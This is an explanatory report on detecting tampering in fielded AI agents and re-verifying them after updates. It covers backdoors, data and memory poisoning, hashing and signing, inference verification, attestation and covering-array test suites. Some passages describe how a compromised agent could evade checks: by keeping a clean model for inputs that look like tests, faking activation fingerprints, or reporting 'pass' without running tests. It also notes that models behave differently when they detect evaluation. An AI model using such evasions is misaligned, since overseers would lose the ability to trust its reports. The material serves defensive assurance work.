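# Testing Fielded AI Agents for Tampering and Re-verifying Them After Updates

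## What a compromised agent is, and how testing continues after fielding

An AI agent is a system in which a learned model chooses actions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents as programs that take "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". Examples include a controller that decides where a satellite points its camera and a language model that reads a company's email and issues refunds. An agent is fielded once it is in operational use, outside the developer's test environment. Developers usually test agents before fielding them. Periodic field testing then runs automated tests on each agent in service to find out whether an adversary has altered it. Re-verification tests an agent after an update to establish whether the earlier assurance still holds.

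A compromise is an unauthorized change that an adversary makes to an agent or to something it depends on. This is narrower than the definition of "AI corruption" in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter written for the US Air Force, which also includes accidents such as fog over a sensor. Fog is not a compromise, though its effect on a test score may look the same. A one-off trick, such as sticking tape on a stop sign so that a car misreads it, is not a compromise either, because the car's model is unchanged. The distinction is less clear for agents that keep notes, because a deceptive web page causes a lasting change if the agent writes its content into memory.

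*AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, distinguishes two kinds of compromise, sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, so an ordinary performance check has a fair chance of detecting it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker and may not affect its performance.

The usual form of subversion is the backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. NIST's example is an image classifier that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a square of white pixels is in the picture. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. That rarity also defeats routine checks. If a trigger turns up in one input out of a million, a check on 10,000 ordinary inputs misses it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. The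 National Academies call testing every possible trigger "intractable". IAPS also describes "secret loyalties", where a model works for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger, but it treats the sophisticated version as a future possibility that is beyond existing models.

### Where an adversary can make the change

An agent is more than its model, and an adversary can alter any of the following.

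- The weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. A team downloads a ready-made model from a public site, and the copy already contains a backdoor.
- The data the model learns from, before or after fielding. IAPS reports that in 2025 a lone security researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, through text in public code repositories. Data collected in service is exposed too: a smuggling fleet could behave so innocently on one route that a retrained model stops paying attention to it.
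- Memory, the notes or records an agent carries from one task to the next. A false entry tells a customer-service agent that a certain account always qualifies for refunds.
- Instructions, above all the system prompt, the standing text that tells a language model what its job is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the case of a shared library of prompt templates with hidden instructions in them, which every agent that adopts a template then carries.
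- Tools, meaning the programs and services the agent calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the malicious part may be in a tool's code or merely in its name or description, which the agent reads when it decides what to use.
- Hardware. Induced faults in a memory chip can change a stored number while the model's file on disk stays intact.

Some of these changes take little effort. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a finding that poisoning 0.01% of the preference data (the human judgments used to tune a model) measurably shifted behaviour, and that larger models were not reliably more resistant. It also describes MINJA, an attack on an agent's memory by someone who could only send it queries. The attacker's records were stored in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8% on average. These results come from research settings, so they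 show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

The seriousness of the threat is disputed. The National Academies committee judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections, and it put conventional cyber defence first. That seems right for a model locked inside a military network. It is less reassuring for an agent that installs add-ons from a public registry, and it does not help much against the smuggling fleet, which never touches the network. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents, with the largest share aimed at tools and the layer through which agents act. The count covers attacks described by researchers and incident reports, which may not be the ones adversaries prefer. The paper also found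 that harmful content is often inserted some time before it is activated, so an agent can pass a test while already carrying that content and act on it days later.

### Checking files, running tests, watching behaviour

People often use "monitoring" for everything that happens after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any type of measurement, including repeated testing. For finding tampering, the term is too broad because it covers three activities that are used to answer different questions.

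| Activity | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that files are unaltered | Are the stored weights, code and settings the ones the developer approved? | Tampering that took place before approval, or in something nobody fingerprinted |
| Running test inputs | Does the agent respond as it did before, or as it should, to inputs the tester chose? | A backdoor whose trigger no test contains |
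| Watching live behaviour | Is the agent acting within its limits on the inputs it actually meets? | Behaviour that has not happened yet, and harmful acts that look ordinary |

A file check usually compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. With a sound hash function, even a one-bit change gives a different fingerprint. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the file is the approved one, which may have been bad from the start. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that a poisoned add-on skill can change what an agent does in ways that hash verification does not reveal.

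Running test inputs checks an agent's behaviour directly, however the agent was compromised. Testers can choose inputs systematically, for instance with covering arrays, which guarantee that every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once, but no finite set of inputs contains every possible trigger. Backdoor scanners, which search the model itself for planted behaviour, are one attempt to fill this gap. Rao and colleagues note two further complications. An AI system may answer the same input differently on two occasions, so one changed answer is weak evidence of tampering. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in service.

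Live monitoring has the advantage of observing the real trigger when it arrives, but by then the agent may already have acted. The National Academies committee accepts this limit and recommends testing the monitor by staging a simulated backdoor attack that makes the model fail, then checking whether the monitor detects it.

Verifying an agent's configuration, monitoring its operation, and reassessing it do not replace one another. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense's AI office and its research partners, lists them separately among operators' duties after fielding, with reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes.

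### The framework of Lanus and colleagues

The idea of testing each fielded agent for compromise, and testing it again after repair, comes from *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus et al., 2021). The paper starts from the "Vee" model, a standard picture of how engineers build complex systems. Down the left arm of the V, engineers turn the customer's needs into requirements for the whole system, then for its subsystems, then for single parts. At the bottom, they build the parts. Up the right arm, they put the parts together and check each level against the requirements at the same height on the left, from the specifications for single parts to the customer's needs for the finished system.

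The basic V model ends at delivery, which suits a bridge better than a machine that continues to learn. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, later kept the V and sorted existing techniques into development, acquisition and sustainment (the period in which the owner keeps the system running) to avoid radical changes to established processes. Lanus and colleagues instead extend the model with a "T" phase, in which testing continues while the system operates, and a "P" phase, which feeds the results back so that engineers can act on them. They argue that a fielded system keeps changing, through code pushes (updates the developer sends out) and through its own learning.

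The paper discusses tampering in two sentences. One proposes automated tests of each fielded agent for compromise, and the other provides for a new round of independent tests after the agents receive updates. They do not settle which tests to run, how often to run them, or what should count as an alarm. No experiment supports these proposals. The framework is a proposal with an illustrative use case and has yet to be evaluated on others, so the paper gives no detection or false alarm rates.

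The use case is a constellation of satellites that watches shipping. Suppose each satellite carries a camera and a learned model that picks out ships and decides where to look next. The satellites share their findings, keep learning from what they see, and receive updates from a ground station. An adversary who wants certain vessels to pass unseen plants a backdoor in one satellite so that it overlooks any ship with a particular pattern painted on the deck. If one ship in 10,000 carries the pattern, the satellite's detection rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice in a routine performance report.

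The example also shows why the proposal refers to *each* agent. The satellites may have been identical at launch, but an adversary can compromise one without touching the others, so a clean result from one is weak evidence about the rest. A compromised satellite can also do harm beyond its own camera, because the others rely on its reports.

The two sentences do not define "independent" precisely enough. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines an independent test dataset as one that shares no item with the data used to train, tune or routinely test the model, and that the developers do not get to see. Without these conditions, a developer could tune the update to the test, even unintentionally.

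Since 2021, official bodies have taken up the general idea of testing in service. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing that extends into training and operations. The 2024 manual requires operational testing to continue through operations and sustainment, and its methods include combinatorial testing, the family that covering arrays belong to. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists continuous and adversarial testing. These are directives and recommendations, not trials. The manual also does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), because test procedures for them have not matured. It therefore excludes language-model agents and any satellite controller trained by reinforcement learning. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still described best practices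 and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent.

### Why a learning agent is the hard case

If an agent's weights never change, any difference from the approved version is either an unauthorized change or a fault. This rule fails for an agent that keeps learning, because learning also changes the weights. Kapusta and colleagues call this learning "internal drift", since from the tester's point of view the system is no longer the one that passed. Two healthy satellites that watch different seas will differ from each other within months, and neither will match the file that the developer approved.

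A difference between two tests is much stronger evidence of tampering if a satellite's weights are frozen than if it keeps learning. Suppose an adversary alters one satellite in a thousand between the tests, and that tampering always leaves a visible difference. If the weights are frozen, and innocent faults alter them in one case in 100,000, then about 99 in 100 differences are due to tampering. If the satellite learns every week, a difference appears every time whether or not anyone tampered with it, so finding one leaves the probability of tampering at one in a thousand.

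An agent's surroundings change as well. The National Academies committee mentions dirt on a sensor, gradual changes to landscapes in satellite images, and updates to sensor software, all of which can shift an agent's inputs and lower its performance without an adversary. An adversary can also disguise tampering as ordinary learning by feeding the agent data that changes it slightly at each retraining. Detecting a change in a learning agent is therefore not enough. A tester also has to determine whether the known updates, recorded training data and conditions in service explain the change, and whether the agent still meets the requirements that were supposed to hold however much it learned.

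### The cycle

Put in order, and filled out where the two sentences of the 2021 framework are silent, the work runs as follows.

1. Reference. Before launch, the developer and an independent tester record the satellite's files, settings and measured behaviour in a trusted form.
2. Tests. At intervals, automated tests run on each satellite in orbit, and the ground station compares the results with the reference.
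3. Alarm. A result differs from the reference by more than a limit that the operator fixed in advance.
4. Diagnosis. Investigators find out whether the cause is an adversary, ordinary learning, a dirty lens or chance.
5. Update. Engineers repair or retrain the agent, or carry out a rollback, a return to an earlier trusted version.
6. Re-verification. Testers who did not build the update check it before release and again once it is in orbit, looking also for regressions, cases that the old version handled and the new one fails.
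7. New reference. The version that passes becomes the standard for the next round of tests, together with any tampering that the tests failed to find.

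## Recording a trusted reference before fielding

The developer and an independent tester have to record both parts of the reference while they still have good reason to trust the agent. The first part describes the agent's files (weights, code, settings, instructions and tool definitions). The second describes its behaviour through a set of test inputs, the agent's answers, and how much the answers varied when the tester ran the same input many times.

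It is easy to leave something out of the reference. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which model produced an answer, computes hashes of a model's main weights and their scaling data. It adds that a full registry must also record the model's remaining parameters, the rule for choosing each next word, and the versions of the software that runs the model and of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). For an agent that issues refunds, the list also includes the system prompt, the memory at launch, and the name, description and code of every tool. Tools that run on someone else's server are harder to record, because their owner can change the code without touching the agent's files. For these tools, the operator can record the description the agent receives, but has to store answers to some test calls in place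 of the code.

Prompt text can change without tampering. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template of one Llama model inserts the current date. When their test runs extended over two days, the change in date caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different answers on different chips. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else, and a field tester would have to do the same.

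### Hashes and signatures

The hashes used in a file check have a fixed length, however large the file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 256 bits (32 bytes), and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The ground station can therefore store 32 bytes instead of a copy of a model that takes up many gigabytes.

A hash does not show who computed it. An adversary who can replace the weights on a satellite may also be able to replace a hash stored next to them. A digital signature solves this with two linked keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but cannot produce a signature for a different one. Model signing applies this to a whole model. The developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list, and the satellite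 checks the signature and the hashes before it loads anything. An attacker would then have to steal the private key, so the key belongs on a machine separate from both the training computers and the fielded agents.

A signature shows that the holder of the key approved these files and that nobody has changed them since. Like a matching hash, it cannot show that the files were clean to begin with, so a developer can unknowingly sign a downloaded model that contains a backdoor. It helps if the developer starts recording earlier, hashing the weights on arrival, again after training, and at each handover. IAPS also calls for tamper-proof logs and for auditable records of what data a model was trained on and where that data came from. If someone later finds that a source was poisoned, investigators can use these records to work out which agents are affected, although the records do not make the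 data clean.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Comparing a model's answers is less clear-cut than comparing two copies of a file, because an untouched model's answers can vary from run to run. One cause is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. The tester can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls only sampling and does not remove numerical differences.

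The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order depends on the type and number of GPUs, the chips that run most large models. It also depends on how many users' requests the server handles together, because the size of this batch affects how the chip divides up its sums.

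Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that varying batch size is the main reason language-model services give inconsistent answers at temperature zero. The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower in a separate trial on a smaller model, where the better version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

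When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one a model picks, and everything after that token can then differ too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit number format, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point across the setups, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format that doubles memory use and running time. On a contest of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. A drop of several points on a short test is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

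The issue persists in newer work, though there are better remedies. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of NVIDIA GPU in September 2026 and found that between 31% and 100% of test problems, depending on the model and test, produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU, up to 25% of comparisons differed only because the mix of requests in the batch had changed. Their software keeps the order of additions constant in the model's matrix multiplications. It removed all differences between GPU types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and left one differing test problem in the twelfth. The three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

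Quantization changes a model's weights by storing them with fewer bits to save memory. A quantized copy therefore has a different hash and isn't really the same model, even if the developer sells it under the same name. If engineers quantize a model to fit on a satellite, they have to record the reference from the quantized version.

A satellite that processes one image at a time on one chip may be easier to test than a language model on a shared server. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results, bit for bit. As long as the chip, software and batch size stay fixed, the tester may be able to require the satellite's answers to match its earlier ones exactly. Comparisons with a copy on the ground that runs on a different chip will still need some tolerance.

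### Measuring a tolerance

A tester who compares only the final text misses shifts in the probabilities behind it, which can occur long before a word changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured these shifts by running each test question 50 times alongside other questions chosen at random, then computing the standard deviation σ and the range of each candidate token's probability over the runs. With N runs, the error in the estimate of σ is about σ/√(2(N − 1)), so 50 runs give σ to within roughly 10%, while five runs give it only to within about 35%.

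Most probabilities hardly moved. Those that did were mostly between 0.1 and 0.9, where probabilities are more sensitive to small changes in the model's raw scores. If only two tokens compete and the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and a small change ε in d moves p by about p(1 − p)ε. Cooper and colleagues measured a typical shift of about 0.06 in this score gap between GPU types, which would move a probability of 0.5 by 1.5 percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.06 points. A single tolerance for all tokens would therefore be too strict for probabilities near 0.5 and too loose for those near 0 or 1, so the reference should store the spread of each token's probability.

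The spread also depends on the hardware and load under which the tester measures it. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The studies are not directly comparable, because the first used a single GPU and changed the neighbouring questions, while the second compared hardware setups with two or four GPUs. The safest course is to measure the spread on the hardware and under the load the agent will have in service, and to measure it again if either changes.

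Even a good tolerance produces some false alarms. Suppose the reference holds 1,000 probabilities and the tester flags any that moves by more than 3σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, about three will be flagged in each test of a healthy agent. Change tests, which check whether many small differences add up to a real change, handle this better than a limit on each answer. Widening the limits would also reduce false alarms but would give an adversary more room to hide a change.

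### Checking answers against the approved weights

Stored answers cover only the inputs that the tester chose. Inference verification can also check answers from ordinary service by testing whether the approved weights would have produced them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) presents a method that needs the agent's answer, a trusted copy of the weights, and the seed and settings the agent used. The trusted copy reads the whole answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it, and computes which token it would have chosen at each position.

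The method relies on how common software samples tokens. The software takes each candidate's raw score ℓ, adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce g. If the trusted copy expects token v and the agent produced token a, the score for that position is

(ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₐ + T·gₐ).

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives "approve" a total of 2.3 and "deny" a total of 2.4, so it would output "deny". If the agent wrote "approve", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the agent wrote a word with a total of −3, the score is 5.4, which is too large for rounding to plausibly explain. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs on trusted hardware. On a healthy system, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

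A second method in the same paper compares activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes each token. Sending thousands of them per token would use a lot of bandwidth, so the agent multiplies them by a random matrix it shares with the verifier. This reduces them to a fingerprint of a few numbers, and the verifier measures how far that fingerprint is from its own. A third approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a computer prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs.

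| Method | Published detection | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens (Karvonen and colleagues) | 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens; 8-bit storage of the model's working memory usually within 1,000 to 5,000 | One extra pass over each checked answer; no extra data to send |
| Comparing activations (Karvonen and colleagues) | 4-bit quantization within 2 tokens | One extra pass, plus fingerprints: under 0.5 bytes per token to detect 8-bit working memory on matching hardware, up to 30 on different hardware |
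| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves the calculation as encoded, so no detection rate applies | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token |

The detection figures mean almost perfect separation of altered batches from honest ones, at thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. The proof times come from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days to prove.

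These figures don't measure how often the method detects backdoors, because Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and simulated sampling bugs, but not maliciously altered weights. The method would probably expose a backdoor when it acts, since clean weights would not have produced the attacker's answer. But the verifier has to check that particular answer. If it checks one exchange in 100, a backdoor that acts once has a 99% chance of going undetected. The method would also miss a backdoor that is present in the trusted copy, because the answers would match.

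Here too, tolerating more variation can make changes harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two GPU types as honest for a model with 30 billion parameters, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Running the same model in a different software package caused differences about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. They excluded that package from the honest group, and an operator would also have to choose which setups to count as honest.

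A dishonest provider also has ways around the checks. Spot checks are easy at temperature zero because the verifier needs no seed, but the provider could run the right model only for requests at that temperature. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that a provider could fake activation fingerprints by writing any text it liked, running the correct model over it afterwards, and submitting the fingerprints that result. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that a cryptographic proof of a replay on its standard version of a model is not evidence that the original service ran that version. All the replay methods also need the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer to run the checks.

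### When the agent keeps learning

One fixed hash is no use for a satellite whose weights change with every round of learning. The operator needs a record of how the weights came to change, which a signed chain of checkpoints can provide. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. After each round of learning, the satellite creates a record with

- the hash of the new weights,
- the hash of the data it learned from,
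- the hash of the training code and settings, including any random seed, and
- the hash of the previous record.

In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, wᵢ, dᵢ, cᵢ), where H is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash of record i, and wᵢ, dᵢ and cᵢ are the hashes of the weights, data and code. The satellite signs hᵢ and sends it to the ground station, which adds its own signature and keeps a copy. Each hash depends on the one before, so altering an old record changes every later hash. The satellite can send the record immediately and the bulky images later, since a swapped image would not match the recorded hash.

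If the weights in service match no entry, they changed outside the recorded learning, which gives the operator a clear reason to investigate. If they match, investigators can still rerun the logged training to check whether it produces roughly the recorded weights. A matching chain does not show that the data was trustworthy. For example, the smuggling fleet that behaves innocently to mislead the satellite would appear in the log as ordinary ships. So the tester also runs the same test inputs at each checkpoint and keeps the launch results alongside the latest ones, because each change in a series of small changes may look harmless on its own.

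The same scheme suits an agent with frozen weights and a growing memory. A log records the content, source and time of writing of each new note, so a false refund rule can be traced to the web page or email it came from.

*Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), from staff at the US National Security Agency, proposes a related kind of log for groups of agents that keep learning. The agents would record their positions, internal status, decisions and messages, in order, in a distributed ledger, which is a record that many computers hold and agree on. The paper proposes this mainly because testers can't recreate field conditions exactly, so they need a full account of the information each agent had. A shared ledger would also help against tampering, since a compromised agent could not secretly change a history that the others hold, though it could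 still enter false data about itself.

### Whether to believe the satellite's report

So far the ground station has relied on the satellite's software to report what is running. If that software is compromised, it could still send back the approved hash. In remote attestation, a protected part of the hardware produces a signed report of what the machine has loaded.

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a security chip, in such a way that ordinary software cannot read it.
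2. As the satellite starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it. The chip combines each hash with its running total, which software can add to but cannot overwrite.
3. The ground station sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the running total together with that number.
5. The ground station checks the signature and compares the total with the reference. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.

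Attestation covers only what the chip measured. If the startup process hashes the operating system but not the weights or the system prompt, the attestation report cannot show whether either was changed. The report usually covers the software only as it was loaded, so it will miss a fault that changes a weight in memory an hour later. The ground station also has to trust the security chip and its maker. Testing the model file alone can miss altered hardware too, as *HAMLOCK* (2025) shows with a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it.

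Test results need the same protection. If the satellite runs a test, compares the answers with the reference and radios down "pass", an adversary who controls the satellite can send "pass" without running the test. The ground station should choose the inputs, receive the full answers and compare them with the reference itself. It should also vary the inputs, because an adversary could store the expected answers to a fixed set in advance.

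An adversary with enough memory on board could also keep a clean copy of the model to answer anything that looks like a test. Attestation would help if it covered every program and model on the satellite, including the component that routes inputs between models. Replaying a random sample of ordinary answers on the ground would also help, provided the ground station chooses the sample after the satellite has committed to its answers, for example by sending their hashes. Otherwise the satellite could use the clean copy for only the images it knows the ground station will check.

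## Building the test suite each agent runs in the field

The ground station can now compare a satellite's answers with the reference, but a tester still has to choose which inputs to send, because ordinary images seldom contain a backdoor's trigger. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* suggests combinatorial interaction testing, a software testing method that spreads a limited number of tests over the combinations of conditions an agent can meet.

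The tester first describes each test as a list of settings. Anything that can vary, such as the time of day or the type of ship, is a factor, and the values it can take are its levels. Cloud cover varies continuously, so the tester divides it into bins such as 0–25% and 25–50%. Constraints exclude combinations that cannot occur or that nobody should test. Finally, the tester picks a strength t. At strength 2, also called pairwise testing, every allowed combination of levels of any two factors appears in at least one test.

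For example, four factors with two levels each have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but NIST gives a covering array of strength 2 that needs only five tests. Here is that array with satellite factors filled in.

| Test | Light | Sea | Ship | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Cargo | Open sea |
| 2 | Day | Rough | Fishing | Harbour |
| 3 | Dusk | Calm | Fishing | Harbour |
| 4 | Dusk | Rough | Cargo | Harbour |
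| 5 | Dusk | Rough | Fishing | Open sea |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairs of levels. Each test covers six of the 24 pairs, and five is the fewest tests that can cover them all. But no test has a cargo ship in a rough sea by day, so a backdoor that needs all three of those conditions would stay inactive through the whole suite.

Some tests may combine conditions that can't occur together. Suppose the harbour is closed to cargo ships at dusk, which makes test 4 impossible. Deleting test 4 would leave no test that pairs a cargo ship with dusk, a rough sea or a harbour, though each of those pairs can still occur. The tester should instead give the constraint to the program that builds the array, which can then place those pairs in other tests.

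### Ten factors with four levels

A realistic suite for the satellite would have more factors. The tester might choose ten: the ship's type, size, flag, speed and deck marking, and the cloud cover, sea state, sun angle, region and camera angle. If each has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten factors, and each choice has 4³ = 64 combinations of levels, which makes 7,680 three-way combinations. A single test covers 120 of them, one per choice, so any strength-3 array needs at least 64 tests. The true minimum is higher because some combinations have to appear in more than one test. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a lower limit of 76 tests and a best known array of 112. Its figures for other strengths show how quickly the number of tests grows with strength.

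| Strength | Combinations to include | Fewest tests possible | Best known array in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | At least 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | At least 76 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | At least 304 | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | At least 1,216 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | At least 4,864 | 11,197 |

Gaps like these are normal. Wagner, Colbourn and Simos (2022) note that mathematicians know the exact minimum in very few cases. A tester may also end up with a larger array than the best known one. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, counts 21,964 arrays ready to download from NIST's library but finds some of them substantially larger than the best known, while the standard tables list record sizes without the arrays themselves. NIST (2008) produced its arrays with a program called IPOG-F. Such programs start with every combination of values for the first t factors, then add the other factors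 one at a time, with extra tests for any combinations still missing. The *Covering arrays* module in SageMath, which is free, has a function that tests whether a list is a covering array.

Adding a factor usually requires few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors when the strength and number of levels are fixed. A tester who is unsure whether sun angle matters can therefore usually include it. Raising the strength from 3 to 4, however, multiplies the number of tests by more than four.

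### What the guarantee means for triggers

Suppose the backdoor makes the satellite overlook tankers with a certain deck marking in a certain region. If the tester's model includes tankers, that marking and that region as levels, at least one of the 112 tests shows the satellite such a ship there, even if the tester never suspected tankers or that region. With 112 random tests, the probability of missing the trigger would be (63/64)¹¹², or about 17%.

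A trigger that depends on six factors is much harder to find. If every level is equally likely, a random test matches all six with probability q = (1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection this has to be 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, this gives n ≈ 3/q, or about 12,300 tests.

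A strength-6 array is a better use of that effort. The smallest known one has 11,197 tests and includes all 860,160 six-way combinations, while 12,300 random tests would miss about 43,000 of them. The strength-3 array is of little use against this trigger because any six factors have 4,096 combinations of levels, and its 112 tests can cover at most 112 of those, or 2.7%.

Even a strength-6 array may miss a trigger planted by an adversary. According to NIST, studies of ordinary software have found that the strength, t, rarely needs to be more than 6 to find all errors. But programmers make those errors by accident, while an adversary who knows this rule can add a seventh condition to the trigger.

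Extra conditions do make a trigger harder for the adversary to use. The smugglers can choose their ship's deck marking and speed, but if the trigger also requires heavy cloud and a low sun, they have to wait for the weather. It therefore makes sense to test the factors an adversary controls more thoroughly than the rest. The five ship factors have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so the tester can run all of them and vary the other five factors across the same tests.

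### When a covered trigger still goes undetected

These calculations assume that the trigger lies among the factors and levels the tester has modelled. If the tester lists four deck markings and the smugglers paint a fifth, tests of any strength will miss it. A trigger can also be narrower than a bin. One that needs cloud cover between 40% and 42% falls inside the 25–50% bin, but a random value from that bin has only an 8% chance of meeting the condition.

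The National Academies committee called testing every trigger intractable. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take 256¹⁰⁰ forms, a number with 241 digits, even before counting its possible positions in the image. The committee adds that attackers have techniques for hiding triggers from both people and machines. A covering array makes testing manageable by limiting it to a short list of factors, but its guarantee applies only to that list. The committee suggests testing against threats that red teams (testers who play the adversary) have uncovered, as far as those threats are detectable. The patterns and phrases that a red team finds can be added to a covering array as additional levels.

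The scorer, the program or person that marks the answers, must also check the whole action, including every value the agent passes to a tool. If the satellite fails to report a ship, the error is easy to catch because the tester put the ship in the image. But if the backdoor makes the satellite report the ship 20 kilometres from its true position, a scorer that only checks whether the satellite found a ship will pass it. Similarly, the refund agent may correctly approve a refund but send the wrong account number to the payment tool.

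Some backdoors do not act every time their trigger appears. The q in the formula should therefore be the product of three probabilities: that a test contains the trigger, that the backdoor then acts, and that the scorer recognises the bad action. If the six-factor backdoor acts half the time and the scorer recognises 80% of its bad actions, q falls to 0.4/4,096 and the tester needs about 30,700 random tests. The covering array still ensures that the trigger appears, but if it appears in only one test, the chance of detection is 40%.

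Digital hardware satisfies these conditions more easily than a camera does. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip that activates when certain signals take certain values. The tester can treat each input bit as a factor with two levels, so the model covers the entire current input, and can calculate the correct output exactly. If a Trojan's trigger depends on at most t bits of one input, a strength-t array is certain to include it. A trigger that is one particular 32-bit value is still impractical to find, since it would take about 13 billion random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it. This simple model also doesn't cover Trojans triggered by a sequence of inputs or at a certain time.

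### Evidence from learned systems

Most research on combinatorial testing of AI concerns faults that nobody planted. It often measures combinatorial coverage, the share of possible t-way combinations that a dataset contains. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives an example with four animals described by three two-valued features. The features allow 12 pairs of values, and the animals include 10 of them, so pairwise coverage is 83%.

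Coverage can show where a model is likely to fail. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several angles of rotation. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark it is, and its place on a second network's map of similar images. They split the test images into those whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training and those with at least one new pair.

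| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair | Images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

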